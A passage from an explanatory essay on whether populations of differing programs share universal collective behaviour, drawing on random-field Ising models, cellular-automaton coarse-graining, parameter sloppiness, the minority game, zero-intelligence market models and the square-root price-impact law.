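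In a row of spins, the boundary is the two ends of the block, so the energy it adds stays the same however long the block is. Turning over a long enough block always lowers the total energy. *Ma-Dasgupta renormalization studies of various disordered systems* gives the typical length as 4J²/σ². If the biases are a tenth as strong as the interaction, the row breaks up into stretches of about 400 spins. Halving the biases makes the stretches four times as long.

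On a sheet, cost and gain both grow in proportion to L, and the simple argument is a tie. Kurt Binder broke it by letting the boundary bend to take advantage of favourable fields. *Susceptibility and Percolation in 2D Random Field Ising Magnets* gives his result for the energy of a boundary as roughly

2JL − (σ²/J) L ln L

This falls to zero when L reaches about exp(2J²/σ²), so even very weak biases destroy the order of a large enough sheet. But with biases half as strong as the interaction, the order breaks up only at a width of about 3,000 spins, so a sheet of 1,000 components, 32 to a side, would look ordered.

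In three dimensions, turning over a block 100 spins wide takes about 10,000J of energy and releases only about 1,000σ, so order should survive weak biases. Physicists argued about this for years. According to *Random Field Ising Model*, a calculation by another method suggested that order needed more than three dimensions, and experiments at first seemed to support this, because samples cooled in a field showed no long-range order. John Imbrie settled the theoretical question in 1984 by showing that the three-dimensional model is ordered at zero temperature if the random fields are weak.

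Random fields disorder spins more easily when the spins can turn freely. Such spins can rotate gradually across the whole block instead of flipping at a sharp boundary, so the energy required scales only as L^(d−2). *Disorder in quantum many-body systems* (2018) uses this scaling to put the borderline at four dimensions, so weak random fields destroy the order of these spins in an ordinary three-dimensional solid.

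The Imry–Ma argument doesn't apply when every component responds to every other, because no block then has a boundary of its own. With biases h_i added to the earlier model, m must equal the average of tanh(Km + h_i). If half the biases are +0.5 and half are −0.5, order appears once K reaches 1/(1 − tanh² 0.5), or about 1.27 instead of 1, so stronger coupling can make up for moderate biases. If the biases are larger than about 0.66 in magnitude, m jumps from zero to a finite value as K increases, so there is no exponent β to measure.

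### Components that err together

Harris's argument and Imry and Ma's both assume that random differences are independent, so that their sum grows in proportion to the square root of their number. Differences between programs may not be independent. Two firms that build trading agents on the same language model are likely to get agents with the same tendencies, whatever instructions each firm adds.

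Suppose that each of N components has a bias with variance σ², and that any two biases have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their sum contains N terms of σ², one for each component, and N(N − 1) terms of ρσ², two for each pair. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

As N grows, the second term approaches zero, leaving only the first. The average of N correlated components has the same variance as the average of N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones.

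| Components | Equivalent independent number, ρ = 0.01 | Equivalent independent number, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 | 50 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 10 |

With a correlation of 0.1, the average bias of a thousand components is typically 0.32σ, about the same as for ten independent ones, and adding another 999,000 components makes almost no difference. For a thousand independent components, it would be 0.03σ.

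One can split each bias into a shared part, with variance ρσ², and an individual part. The individual parts behave as Imry and Ma assumed. The shared part acts as a uniform field on the whole population, which is relevant, so coarse-graining makes it larger. If the shared bias is strong enough, nearly all the programs will choose the same option even when none of them can see the others. An observer who recorded only the final choices might conclude that the programs had reached a consensus by following one another. To tell the two apart, a researcher could first run the programs in isolation, or change the names and order of the options to see whether the choice changes with them.

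### Summaries that predict themselves

Spins are simple even when they differ from one another, but a program can in principle carry out any computation, and there is no general shortcut for finding out what it will do. This might seem to rule out a simple description of many programs together. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for such descriptions in some of the smallest programs.

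An elementary *cellular automaton* is a row of cells, each black or white. At every step, all the cells update at once, and each cell's new colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. A rule assigns a new colour to each of the eight possible patterns of three cells, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules.

To coarse-grain a rule A, Israeli and Goldenfeld divide the row into blocks of N cells and choose a summary P that turns each block into one coarse cell. They then look for a rule B that the coarse cells obey. The condition is

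P(A^N(x)) = B(P(x)) for every starting row x

where A^N means N steps of rule A. Updating the detailed row and then summarising it must give the same result as summarising it first and updating the summary. In mathematical terms, summarising and updating must commute. When they do, someone who wants only the summary can discard the details at the start and run B.

Rule 105 shows how this works. A cell becomes black if an even number of the three cells (itself and its neighbours) are black. Write 1 for black and 0 for white, and ⊕ for addition in which 1 ⊕ 1 = 0. The new value of cell n is then

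1 ⊕ x_(n−1) ⊕ x_n ⊕ x_(n+1)

Applying the rule a second time makes most of the terms cancel in pairs, which leaves

x_(n−2) ⊕ x_n ⊕ x_(n+2)

Now group the cells in pairs, and colour a coarse cell black if its two cells match. The formula for two steps combines the left-hand cells of three neighbouring pairs, and separately their right-hand cells. The coarse cell's new colour is therefore P₁ ⊕ P₂ ⊕ P₃, where P₁, P₂ and P₃ are the old colours of the three coarse cells. This is rule 150, in which a cell becomes black if an odd number of the three are black. Coarse-graining rule 150 gives rule 150 again, so it is a fixed point.

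Most ways of summarising pairs of cells don't yield a rule B. Suppose that a coarse cell were black only if both of its cells were black. If a black pair has a white pair on each side, it is still black after two steps of rule 105. If the left-hand pair is white–black instead, its coarse cell is still white, but the middle pair ends up black–white, so the middle coarse cell turns white. The same coarse cells can therefore lead to different results, so no rule B exists for this summary.

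Israeli and Goldenfeld found a working summary for 240 of the 256 rules, or 94%. They suspected that more computing power would let them find one for each of the other 16. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, later searched exhaustively for coarse-grainings from one elementary rule to another with blocks of up to seven cells, and found none for those 16. It is still unknown whether any exists.

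Rule 146 provides one of the more informative successes. It produces patterns that look random, but an observer who records only whether each block of three cells is entirely black sees a pattern that follows rule 128, under which black regions shrink steadily from their edges. Changing a single cell can alter the detailed pattern over an ever-widening area without affecting what this observer records.

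Rule 110 can carry out any computation, so no method can answer every question about what it will eventually do. One summary that works for it marks a five-cell pattern that the rule never produces. The pattern can occur only in the starting row, so the coarse row is blank from then on. This summary counts among the 240, but it gives almost no information about the rule. Another automaton, which Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik designed to imitate all others, gives a better result. Its cells have 14 possible states, and its designers left some entries of the update table open. Israeli and Goldenfeld filled these with an instruction to stay the same and found a four-colour summary in which every coarse cell keeps its colour for ever. The summary captures only three kinds of lasting structure, but it can be predicted indefinitely, unlike the automaton's full behaviour.

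So unlimited computing ability in the components does not by itself prevent a simple large-scale description. But all the cells in these experiments follow the same rule, and Israeli and Goldenfeld think this is why coarse-graining succeeds so often. The update table for blocks of seven cells has about two million entries, but eight binary digits generate all of them, so the table has many regularities that a summary can use. A row of cells with different rules would also need a list of which cell follows which rule.

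Coarse-graining can make a difference between components more common, as the algebra for rule 105 shows. Suppose one cell follows rule 105 in a row that otherwise follows rule 150, and matching pairs are summarised as before. Over two steps, that cell's effect on itself cancels, but its effect on each neighbour remains. The two neighbours are in different pairs, so two coarse cells now follow rule 105. There are half as many coarse cells as cells, so the share following rule 105 has quadrupled. Summarising and updating still commute in this case.

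Noise is another problem. Some fixed points, including rule 150, build structure at every scale, but *Renormalization of cellular automata and self-similarity* (2011) finds that any randomness in the updates destroys that structure at large scales. Language-model agents usually choose partly at random, so an exact condition for a noiseless row is too strict for them. *Software in the natural world* (2024) develops a version of the commuting condition for random processes. This version requires the states that matter for predicting the summary to be groupings of the states that matter for predicting the full system.

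### Counting the parameters that matter

For most populations of programs, nobody knows a fixed point or a summary that works. *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (Machta, Chachra and colleagues, 2013) proposes a measure that needs neither. It shows how many of a model's parameters someone could infer from its large-scale behaviour.

A model with parameters θ gives each possible observation x a probability P(x). The *Fisher information matrix* has an entry for each pair of parameters:

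g_ab = −⟨∂² log P(x)/∂θ_a ∂θ_b⟩

where the brackets denote an average over observations. If a small change to the parameters alters the probabilities a lot, the corresponding part of the matrix is large. Its eigenvectors are combinations of parameters, and each eigenvalue measures how strongly the observations depend on that combination. Machta and colleagues call a combination *stiff* if the eigenvalue is large and *sloppy* if it is small. An eigenvalue a hundred times smaller means that an experimenter needs a hundred times as much data to measure the combination equally well.

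The first example is particles that hop along a line. At each step, a particle stays where it is or moves up to three places left or right, so the model has seven parameters, one probability for each possible outcome. All the particles start at the same point, and the observer counts how many are at each position after t steps.

After one step, the counts give the seven probabilities directly. All seven eigenvalues equal 1, so no parameter matters more than another. After many steps, the eigenvalues spread out. Machta and colleagues derive how each eigenvalue changes with time for particles with no average drift.

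| What the combination changes | Eigenvalue proportional to | Factor when the time quadruples |
|---|---|---|
| Total number of particles | t^(3/2) | 8 |
| Drift | t^(1/2) | 2 |
| Rate of spreading (diffusion constant) | t^(−1/2) | 1/2 |
| Skewness | t^(−3/2) | 1/8 |
| Tails | t^(−5/2) | 1/32 |

These are nearly the quantities in the earlier table of cumulants, in the same order, because a particle's position is a sum of independent hops. The standard diffusion equation stops at the third row because, if no particles appear or vanish and nothing pushes them sideways, the rate of spreading is the most important combination left. That rate cannot be zero in a random process, so skewness is always less important.

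Machta and colleagues then applied the method to an Ising model on a 64 × 64 grid at its critical point, with 13 parameters: a field and 12 couplings to nearby spins. When they observed every spin, two parameter combinations, corresponding to the field and the distance from the critical temperature, had larger eigenvalues than the rest, which were of similar size. They then observed only some of the spins, spaced increasingly far apart. The two large eigenvalues hardly changed, but the others shrank at rates the renormalization group predicts. The method therefore recovers the relevant directions in a case where physicists already knew them.

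Parameter space compression can be used on a simulation when no theory is available. *Numerical parameter space compression and its application to microtubule dynamic instability* (2018) applies it to microtubules, protein filaments in cells that grow steadily and then suddenly shrink. A researcher could do the same with trading programs by slightly changing each program's memory, caution or tendency to follow others, rerunning the market many times, and recording how the distribution of prices changes. If two or three combinations of these settings account for nearly all the change, the other combinations hardly affect prices.

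This would be weaker evidence than a universality class. The eigenvalues describe small changes to a particular model, so they don't show what would happen if a firm replaced its program with one of a different design. They also depend on the units of the parameters and on what the researcher records. *Information topology identifies emergent model classes* (2014) points out that a parameter space has no natural measure of distance until someone chooses what to observe. Machta and colleagues add that experiments designed to measure one parameter at a time should show no hierarchy.

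### Conditions for a mixed population

For different algorithms to behave collectively like members of one universality class, their population would have to meet several conditions:

- The programs' biases nearly cancel, and the correlation between them is small compared with 1/N. For 1,000 programs, a correlation of 0.001 already halves the equivalent independent number.
- No program, and no small group of similar programs, keeps a fixed share of the influence as the population grows.
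- Differences in how strongly the programs follow others pass the Harris criterion, or the researcher compares the population with the disordered class instead of the pure one.
- A summary such as the leading option's share of the population is enough to predict its own next value, at least approximately. A researcher can test this by starting two runs with the same share but with different programs holding the leading option. If the runs then diverge systematically, the summary leaves out something that matters.
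- Each program's update rule stays fixed while the researcher observes the population.

A program that learns can still meet the last condition if its learning procedure is fixed, because the researcher can count what it has learned as part of its state. The researcher then has more quantities to summarise, and it must be possible to predict the summary's later values from its current ones, without information about what each program has learned.

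Changes from outside, such as a firm updating its software halfway through a run, need a separate test. *Contact process with simultaneous spatial and temporal disorder* (2022) describes one for a simple model of a spreading infection. Fixed differences between places do not alter the model's exponents if dν is greater than 2. Random changes over time that affect every place at once leave the exponents unchanged only if a second exponent, which describes how long fluctuations last, is greater than 2. The infection model fails both tests. Both tests assume that the differences or changes do not depend on how the infection is spreading, which would not be true of firms that rewrite their programs after a crash.

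## The minority game: a solved population of adaptive algorithms

The minority game, a toy market, nearly meets these conditions. Its players are simple programs that learn by a fixed procedure and have equal influence, and physicists have worked out much of their collective behaviour exactly.

The minority game grew out of the El Farol bar problem, which the economist W. Brian Arthur posed in 1994. Every Thursday, each member of a population decides whether to go to a bar that is enjoyable only when it isn't too full. A forecast that everyone believes tends to be wrong, because if everyone expected a quiet evening, they would all go. Arthur therefore gave each person several rules for predicting attendance from past weeks, and assumed that people act on whichever of their rules has done best. In 1997 Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang reduced this to a choice between two equivalent options,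 where whoever picks the less popular one wins. Each player tries to predict what the whole population will do, so the players are strategic components, though very limited ones.

### How to play

*Minority Games* (Yeung and Zhang, 2008) gives the rules in enough detail to program. In each round, an odd number N of players each choose 0 or 1 without communicating, and those on the less crowded side win. All the players know which side won in each of the last M rounds. There are 2^M such histories, and a player's lookup table lists a choice for each one. With M = 3, for example, a table might give 0 after the history 110 and 1 after 101.

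At the start, each player receives S tables, filled in by coin tosses, and keeps them for the whole game. After each round, every table that would have picked the winning side gains a point, whether or not its owner used it. In the next round, each player uses its highest-scoring table, tossing a coin to break ties.

A game with M = 1, S = 2 and three players, X, Y and Z, is small enough to play by hand. The players know only which side won last, so there are four possible tables: *always 0*, *always 1*, *repeat* (choose the side that won last) and *switch* (choose the other side). X has *always 0* and *always 1*, Y has *repeat* and *switch*, and Z has *always 1* and *repeat*. Side 0 won just before the start. All scores are zero, so coin tosses decide which tables the players use first.

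| Round | Last winner | X | Y | Z | Winner | Scores afterwards (*always 0*, *always 1*, *repeat*, *switch*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 (*always 0*) | 0 (*repeat*) | 1 (*always 1*) | 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 (*always 1*) | 0 (*switch*) | 1 (*always 1*) | 0 | 1, 1, 0, 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 (*always 0*, after a coin toss) | 1 (*switch*) | 1 (*always 1*) | 0 | 2, 1, 1, 2 |

In round 1, side 1 wins after a 0, so the tables that give 1 after a 0 gain a point. When the same history recurs in round 3, Y and Z both choose 1, and both lose. Players switch to tables that have done well, and the more players use a table, the worse it does.

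### One control parameter and two phases

Each choice of 1 counts as +1 and each choice of 0 as −1, and A is the total for a round. The volatility σ² is the average of A² over many rounds. If every player tossed a coin, σ² would equal the number of players, N, so the volatility per player, σ²/N, would be 1. With 101 players, the two sides would typically differ by about 10. When volatility is lower, the losing side typically outnumbers the winning side by less, so more players win.

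As Yeung and Zhang recount, Robert Savit and colleagues discovered in 1999 that σ²/N depends on M and N only through their combination

α = 2^M/N

which is the number of possible histories per player. A game with 101 players and M = 5 has nearly the same α as one with 201 players and M = 6, about 0.32, and so nearly the same volatility per player. When α is large, the players do about as well as coin tossers. As α falls, σ²/N drops well below 1, reaches a minimum and then climbs steeply, to values far worse than coin tossing.

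Challet, Marsili and Zecchina, in *Statistical mechanics of systems with heterogeneous agents*, solved the game in the limit of infinitely many players, using methods physicists had developed for magnets with random couplings. Here, the random tables are the quenched differences. For S = 2, the transition is at α_c = 0.3374. Their formulas give σ²/N of about 0.11 there, so the two sides in a game of 101 would typically differ by 3 or 4 instead of 10.

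Their solution depends on a quantity H, which measures how predictable the game is. Each history has an average value of A over the rounds that follow it, and H is the mean of the squares of these averages over all histories. H is zero only if neither side has an advantage after any history. Challet and colleagues show that the players' learning always moves the population towards lower H, although no player tries to make the game unpredictable.

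*Exact solution of a modified El Farol's bar problem*, by Marsili, Challet and Zecchina, explains whether H can reach zero by comparing the number of histories with the number of players that still switch between tables. Each history adds one condition to satisfy, and the population can adjust only through the switching players, because the others have settled on one table for good. At the transition, with S = 2, the number of switching players exactly equals the number of histories. An α_c of 0.3374 therefore means that about a third of the players are still switching and two thirds have settled.

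Above α_c there are too many histories for the population to balance, so after some of them one side wins more often than the other. A newcomer who noticed this could profit. The population reaches the same steady state whatever scores the tables start with.

Below α_c, H is zero and the history does not help predict the next winner. The steady state now depends on the starting scores. With so few histories, many players have tables that agree, so large groups choose the same side together. As in the three-player game, the side that wins after a given history tends to lose the next time that history occurs. The difference between the two sides then grows in proportion to N, whereas for coin tossers it grows only as √N.

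The transition also has critical exponents. The order parameter H vanishes as (α − α_c)² when α approaches α_c from above. Marsili and colleagues find the same power for any number of tables S, although α_c is approximately S/2 − 0.66 and so rises to about 0.84 with three tables. Magnets can similarly share exponents but have different critical temperatures.

### Details that make no difference

The evidence that details are irrelevant comes from the exact solution and from simulations of altered games, neither of which involved coarse-graining the players.

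The solution shows that a large population gives the same result whether a table's entries are +1 or −1 or any other random numbers with a mean of zero and a variance of 1. This holds for much the same reason as the central limit theorem, since A is a sum of many entries.

Players can also learn at different rates. In a version by Marsili and colleagues, each player chooses a table with probability proportional to exp(Γ_i U) instead of always using the best one. Here U is the table's score and Γ_i measures how strongly player i responds to scores. H still falls to its minimum for any mixture of Γ_i. Above α_c there is only one minimum, so populations that respond weakly or strongly to scores end up in the same collective state. Below α_c this no longer holds, and volatility is higher when players respond more strongly.

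Forgetting is different from learning slowly. In *Minority games with finite score memory*, Challet, De Martino and colleagues let old scores fade gradually. No player then settles permanently on one table, and the volatility can fall very low, stay there for a while and rise again.

Li, VanDeemen and Savit, in *The Minority Game with Variable Payoffs*, found that changing the payoffs left the volatility curve and the position of the transition essentially the same, except that at very small α the standard game was slightly less volatile. They simulated up to 201 players under rules that strongly rewarded small minorities, and others that rewarded large ones. In one version with 101 players, members of a minority of exactly 45 earned ten times the usual amount. To benefit from a prize for small minorities, players would have to take turns, losing most rounds to win a few valuable ones. Scoring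 each table by its average success doesn't lead them to do this.

### Real and invented histories

Tables list responses to the past, so M seems to measure how much the players remember. Andrea Cavagna tested this in *Irrelevance of memory in the minority game* (1999) by replacing the true history in each round with a random string of M digits, the same for every player. Tables still scored points for picking the real winner.

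When Cavagna gave all 101 players the same invented history, the volatility matched that of the original game at every M he tried, with the same minimum and the same dependence on α. When he gave each player a different invented history, they no longer coordinated and did no better than if they had tossed coins. He concluded that the players need to have the same information, but that it need not be true.

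Later work narrowed this strong universality claim. In *Relevance of memory in Minority Games* (2000), Challet and Marsili showed that it fails above α_c. Each new history is the old one with its first digit removed and the latest winner added at the end. If side 1 usually wins after 0110, then 1101 will occur more often than 1100. Some histories therefore become common and others rare, which reduces the effective number of histories and so the effective α. Above the transition, a smaller α means lower volatility, so players do somewhat better with real histories than with uniformly random ones.

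Random histories would still give the right answer if the experimenter drew them with the right frequencies. However, those frequencies depend on the players' tables, and the experimenter learns the frequencies only by running the real game.

Below α_c neither side has an advantage after any history, so all histories are about equally common, and Challet and Marsili thought Cavagna was right in this range. Ho, Man and colleagues later ran much larger simulations, with up to 3,232 players, in *Memory Is Relevant In The Symmetric Phase Of The Minority Game*. When α was below about 0.2, real histories gave a higher volatility than random ones. The volatility per player also rose with N at a fixed α, so α alone no longer determined it. Earlier simulations had missed this because, with only 101 players, the variation between runs hid the difference.

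Ho and colleagues trace the difference to the order in which histories occur. In a crowded game with real histories, the population passes through nearly every history once, and then through nearly all of them again with the opposite winners. After 2^(M+1) rounds, all the tables have roughly equal scores and the game in effect starts again. Players have no reason to stay with one table, so they keep moving in crowds. Random histories don't produce this regular reset, so scores drift further apart, more players stick to one table, and the crowds are a little smaller.

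In *Effective memory of the minority game*, Hung and Liaw measured the effect with 20,001 players. Their figures imply that, at the same α, real histories make the part of the volatility due to crowds about 13% higher than random ones do when there are 16 possible histories, and about 90% higher when there are 1,024. Going through all the histories in a fixed cycle made the volatility higher still.

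| Range of α, with two tables per player | Volatility with real histories, compared with random ones |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.2 | Higher, and the gap widens as the population grows |
| From about 0.2 to 0.3374 | The same, as far as simulations show |
| Above 0.3374 | Lower |

So Cavagna's claim holds for the general shape of the curve, but it holds for the actual volatility only in the middle range. Hung and Liaw leave open whether the minimum is at exactly the same α for every kind of history.

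### Players that count their own effect

In round 1 of the three-player game, X chose 0 and lost, and its unused table *always 1* gained a point. But X would also have lost with that table, because choosing 1 would have put it with Z and left Y alone on the winning side, 0. Y's unused table gained an equally misleading point. Players in the original game ignore their own effect on the result, so they overrate the tables they are not using.

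In a large population this mistake looks harmless. One player makes only 1/N of the choices, and even compared with the typical difference between the two sides, its effect is of order 1/√N. To find out whether it matters, Marsili and colleagues add a small bonus to the score of the table in use. After each round, the score U of a table that recommended choice a (+1 or −1) changes to

U − aA + η if the player used the table, or U − aA if it did not

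(This version also makes the score depend on the size of A, a change that hardly affects the collective behaviour.) Setting η = 0 gives the original game, while η = 1 corrects, on average, for the player's own effect.

A rough estimate shows why such a small correction can matter. The other players contribute about √N to A, but because their contribution sometimes agrees with the table's choice and sometimes opposes it, most of it cancels when averaged over the 2^M histories. This leaves about √N/√(2^M), which is 1/√α. The player's own contribution is only 1, but it doesn't cancel because it always agrees with the table in use. At α = 0.32 the two amounts are 1.8 and 1, whether there are a hundred players or a million. De Martino and Marsili, in *Replica symmetry breaking in the minority game*, note that theories of disordered magnets need a correction for the same reason, since each spin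 influences the neighbours that influence it.

When η = 1, learning lowers the volatility itself instead of H. Each player settles on a single table, and the population ends up close to a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player could do better by changing tables while the others keep theirs. Adding players now always lowers σ²/N, so the steep rise at small α disappears. For S = 2 and α above 1/π (about 0.32), Marsili and colleagues estimate that σ²/N is at least

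[1 − 1/√(πα)]²

and their simulations come close to this bound. At α = 1 it is 0.19, while the solution of the original game gives about 0.35. Below 1/π the bound is zero.

Above α_c, the volatility falls smoothly as η increases from 0 to 1. Below α_c, it drops abruptly as soon as η is greater than zero, and the drop can be several orders of magnitude where there were large crowds. The original game has a continuous range of steady states below α_c, all with H = 0, and its learning rule favours none of them. Even an infinitesimal bonus is therefore enough to move the population to the edge of this range, where players stick to single tables.

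The phase transition changes as well. De Martino and Marsili calculated that the number of Nash equilibria grows exponentially with N, approaching 2^N when α is very small, and confirmed this by listing every equilibrium in games of up to 20 players. With η = 1 there are very many equilibria at every α, so α_c no longer separates two phases. With a smaller bonus there is still a transition, but it separates populations with one steady state from those with very many.

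Real and random histories also differ much more in this version. Once every player has settled on one table, the same history always produces the same winner, so real histories fall into a repeating cycle. In simulations, the cycle's length grows only as the square root of the number of possible histories. As the population grows at fixed α, the effective α and the volatility per player therefore both shrink towards zero. Random histories can't settle into a cycle, so they don't produce this drop in volatility.

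The size of a change to an individual player is a poor guide to whether the change will average out. In the game where a minority of 45 earned a tenfold prize, the prize went to any table that chose the winning side, whether or not a player was using it. The bonus is tiny, but it always favours the table in use, and its effect builds up round after round.

Marsili and colleagues also show that a player's average payoff rises as its own η increases towards 1. Programmers who wanted their programs to win would therefore have a reason to add the bonus to those in the original game.

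### Players that always win

A few players with an unfair advantage can also change the collective result. In *Quantifying a certain "advantage law"*, De Almeida and Menche added a few players to a game of 101 ordinary players. The added players joined the winning side in every round, as if they could see the others' choices first. In one version, they lost if their arrival made that side too crowded.

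In that version, four extra players were enough to worsen coordination. With ten, the minimum in the volatility curve disappeared, and the population did worse than coin tossers at every M. In a second version, the extra players shared the winnings without risk of a penalty. They sometimes reduced the volatility at small M, where it was already high, but at large M the population again did worse than coin tossers.

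One likely reason is that the two sides are almost equal near the transition, where the game works best. In an ordinary game they differ there by only 3 or 4 players, so ten who arrive together can easily turn the smaller side into the larger one. That difference grows only as √N, so a fixed number of such players should matter less in a larger population, while a fixed percentage should matter more. De Almeida and Menche did not test this, since all their games had 101 ordinary players.

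## Financial markets as a test of trader-independent laws

The minority game leaves out most of what happens in a real market, including prices. On a stock exchange, people and programs with different aims, time horizons and amounts of money trade the same shares, and over the years others replace them. Some regularities in prices seem to last through these changes.

A market regularity could hold regardless of who is trading for two reasons. The rules of the exchange may force it on anyone who trades there, much as the rules of chess keep a bishop on squares of one colour whoever is playing. Or the differences between traders, along with many differences between exchanges, may average out under coarse-graining. Changing the rules is one way to distinguish these explanations, because a regularity that comes from the rules should change with them, while a universal one should survive.

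### Traders that bid at random

*Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993) describes an extreme test of whether traders matter. It replaced the students who usually trade in classroom market experiments with programs that had no strategy. Each buyer had a private value for the good and each seller a private cost. They traded in a *continuous double auction*, in which anyone can post a price at any time and a trade happens when a bid meets an offer. The programs chose their bids and offers at random. When buyers could not bid above their value and sellers could not ask for less than their cost, the auctions achieved close to 100% of the possible gains from trade.

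Suppose three buyers value the good at £10, £8 and £3, and three sellers have costs of £2, £4 and £9. Total gains are largest, at £12, when the £10 and £8 buyers buy from the £2 and £4 sellers. Without the restriction, the £3 buyer might buy from the £9 seller and destroy £6 of value. With it, she can buy only from the £2 seller, and only if no one else outbids her first. So the restriction rules out the worst trades and makes other bad ones unlikely.

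Prices depend more on who is trading than the gains from trade do. In 1997 Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten showed that random traders' average price is close to the theoretical equilibrium only when supply and demand are roughly symmetrical. Suppose there are more sellers than buyers, every seller has a cost of £50, and every buyer has a value of £100. Human sellers would undercut one another to avoid being left without a sale, which would push the price towards £50. Random sellers don't undercut one another, and their average price is £75 if the programs draw bids and offers evenly from their permitted ranges, the auction pairs them at random, and each trade takes place at whichever price came first. Every buyer still gets the good, so the gains from trade are as large as they can be.

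*Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicates Gode and Sunder's efficiency results and finds that they also depend crucially on a subtle assumption about the market's rules that earlier researchers had not noticed. One would expect this if the rules produce the efficiency.

### Predicting the spread from the flow of orders

Real stock exchanges also use continuous double auctions. A patient trader sends a *limit order*, which states the worst price she will accept, and the exchange keeps it in a queue called the *order book*. An impatient trader sends a *market order*, which trades immediately at the best price in the book. The gap between the highest bid and the lowest offer is the *spread*.

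Farmer, Patelli and Zovko (2003), in *The Predictive Power of Zero Intelligence in Financial Markets*, modelled an order book in which all of this happens at random. Market orders arrive at an average rate of μ shares per minute, and limit orders at α shares per minute for each unit of price. Traders cancel waiting orders at a rate δ, and every order is for q shares. The average spread is then approximately

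s = (μ/α) f(qδ/μ), where f(x) = 0.28 + 1.86x^(3/4)

If patient traders post orders twice as fast, the spread halves.

Much of this formula follows from the units. The ratio μ/α is a price, and qδ/μ is the only combination of the four quantities that has no units (apart from its own powers). The spread must therefore be μ/α times some function f of qδ/μ, and only f requires a theory of the order book. For the same reason, the rate at which the variance of the price grows must be proportional to 1/α², so doubling the flow of limit orders halves the volatility.

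Farmer and his co-authors measured these rates for eleven London stocks over 21 months, from about six million orders and cancellations. The model explained 96% of the variance between stocks in the spread and 76% in the rate of price diffusion. On logarithmic axes, perfect predictions would lie on a line with a slope of 1. The measured slopes were 0.99 ± 0.10 for the spread and 1.33 ± 0.25 for diffusion. They derived the predictions before looking at the data, and the only free parameter was the width of the band around the best prices within which they counted orders.

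Eleven stocks is a small sample, but *Estimation of Zero Intelligence Models by L1 Data* (2015) tested several models of this kind on 54 pairings of a stock with an exchange. The models had substantial predictive power, especially for heavily traded stocks, and more complicated versions did not do significantly better than a simple one with constant rates.

The traders' strategies still matter because they determine the rates that go into the formula. If alarmed traders cancel their limit orders or stop posting new ones, we can use the formula to calculate how much the spread will widen, but not to find out what alarmed them. Morrison, in *What Does Econophysics Explain*, questions the explanatory value of a method that typically treats agents as having zero intelligence and interacting at random. In this case the model explains why one stock has a wider spread than another, given the orders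 that arrive for each. The explanation depends on how the exchange queues and matches orders, so it would not apply to a market where a dealer quotes prices by telephone and there is no queue.

The model is less accurate about how far an order moves the price, which varies less with qδ/μ in the London data than the model predicts.

### The square-root law of price impact

A fund that wants to buy a large number of shares usually splits the purchase into small *child orders* and sends them over minutes or hours. The purchase as a whole is a *metaorder*. On average, it raises the price by

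I = Yσ√(Q/V)

where Q is the number of shares in the metaorder, V is the number that change hands in a day, σ is the day's volatility, and Y is a number not far from 1. A sale lowers the price by the same formula.

Suppose ten million of a company's shares change hands in a day, and the gap between the day's highest and lowest prices is typically £1. With Y = 0.84, the average for stocks in Tokyo, a fund that buys 100,000 shares raises the price by £1 × 0.84 × √0.01, or 8.4 pence. Buying 400,000 raises it by 16.8 pence, only twice as much. The price follows the same square-root curve while the fund is buying, so the fund overpays on each share by an average of two thirds of the final rise. The total is £5,600 for the smaller purchase and £44,800 for the larger one, so buying four times as many shares costs eight times as much in impact.

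Albert Kyle's classic economic model instead predicts that impact grows in proportion to Q. The square-root formula is also surprising because it leaves out time. Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026) emphasise in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* that a fund buying shares at 1% of market volume has essentially the same impact as one buying the same number ten times more slowly.

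### Every account in Tokyo

Public data rarely show who sent an order, so many earlier studies relied on the records of individual investment firms. These studies' estimates of the exponent ranged from about 0.4 for options to 0.7 for Spanish shares. For *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, Sato and Kanazawa (2024) had data on every order sent to the Tokyo Stock Exchange from January 2012 to November 2019, including codes that let them work out which orders came from the same trader.

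They counted a trader's consecutive market orders in the same direction on one day as a single metaorder. A trader who bought 10, 10, 1 and 5 shares, then sold 3, 2 and 1, then bought 100 would have made three metaorders, of 26, 6 and 100 shares. They then fitted a power law separately for each stock with more than 100,000 metaorders and for each trader with at least 10,000.

To find out how much the estimates would vary by chance, they also simulated prices that follow the square-root law exactly on average, keeping the times of the real metaorders but shuffling their directions.

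| | Number | Mean exponent | Standard deviation | Simulated mean | Simulated standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 2,299 | 0.489 | 0.071 | 0.489 | 0.062 |
| Traders | 1,293 | 0.493 | 0.177 | 0.521 | 0.167 |

(Stocks that traded both before and after a change of computer system in 2015 count twice, and a trader active in two stocks counts as two traders.)

For stocks, the simulation reproduces the exponent's slight shortfall from 0.5 and most of the variation. If the remaining variation reflected real differences, the stocks' true exponents would have a standard deviation of only about 0.035. The coefficient Y does differ between stocks, as critical temperatures differ between magnets. The test on traders is less precise. The simulation overestimates their exponent by 0.021, and subtracting this from the measured mean gives 0.47, slightly below 0.5, but the simulation may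 be too simple to justify such a fine correction.

Sato and Kanazawa also tested two theories in which the exponent depends on how traders split their orders. In one, it depends on the distribution of metaorder sizes, and in the other, on the distribution of the number of child orders. Both distributions differ between stocks, so under either theory the exponent should differ too, but they found no correlation between the exponent and either distribution.

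*Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) uses more recent data, from Apple shares between December 2024 and August 2025, and finds that a square-root curve fits them better than a straight line or a logarithm. It is a weaker test than the one in Tokyo because it fixes the exponent at one half instead of estimating it, and has to reconstruct metaorders from anonymous trades.

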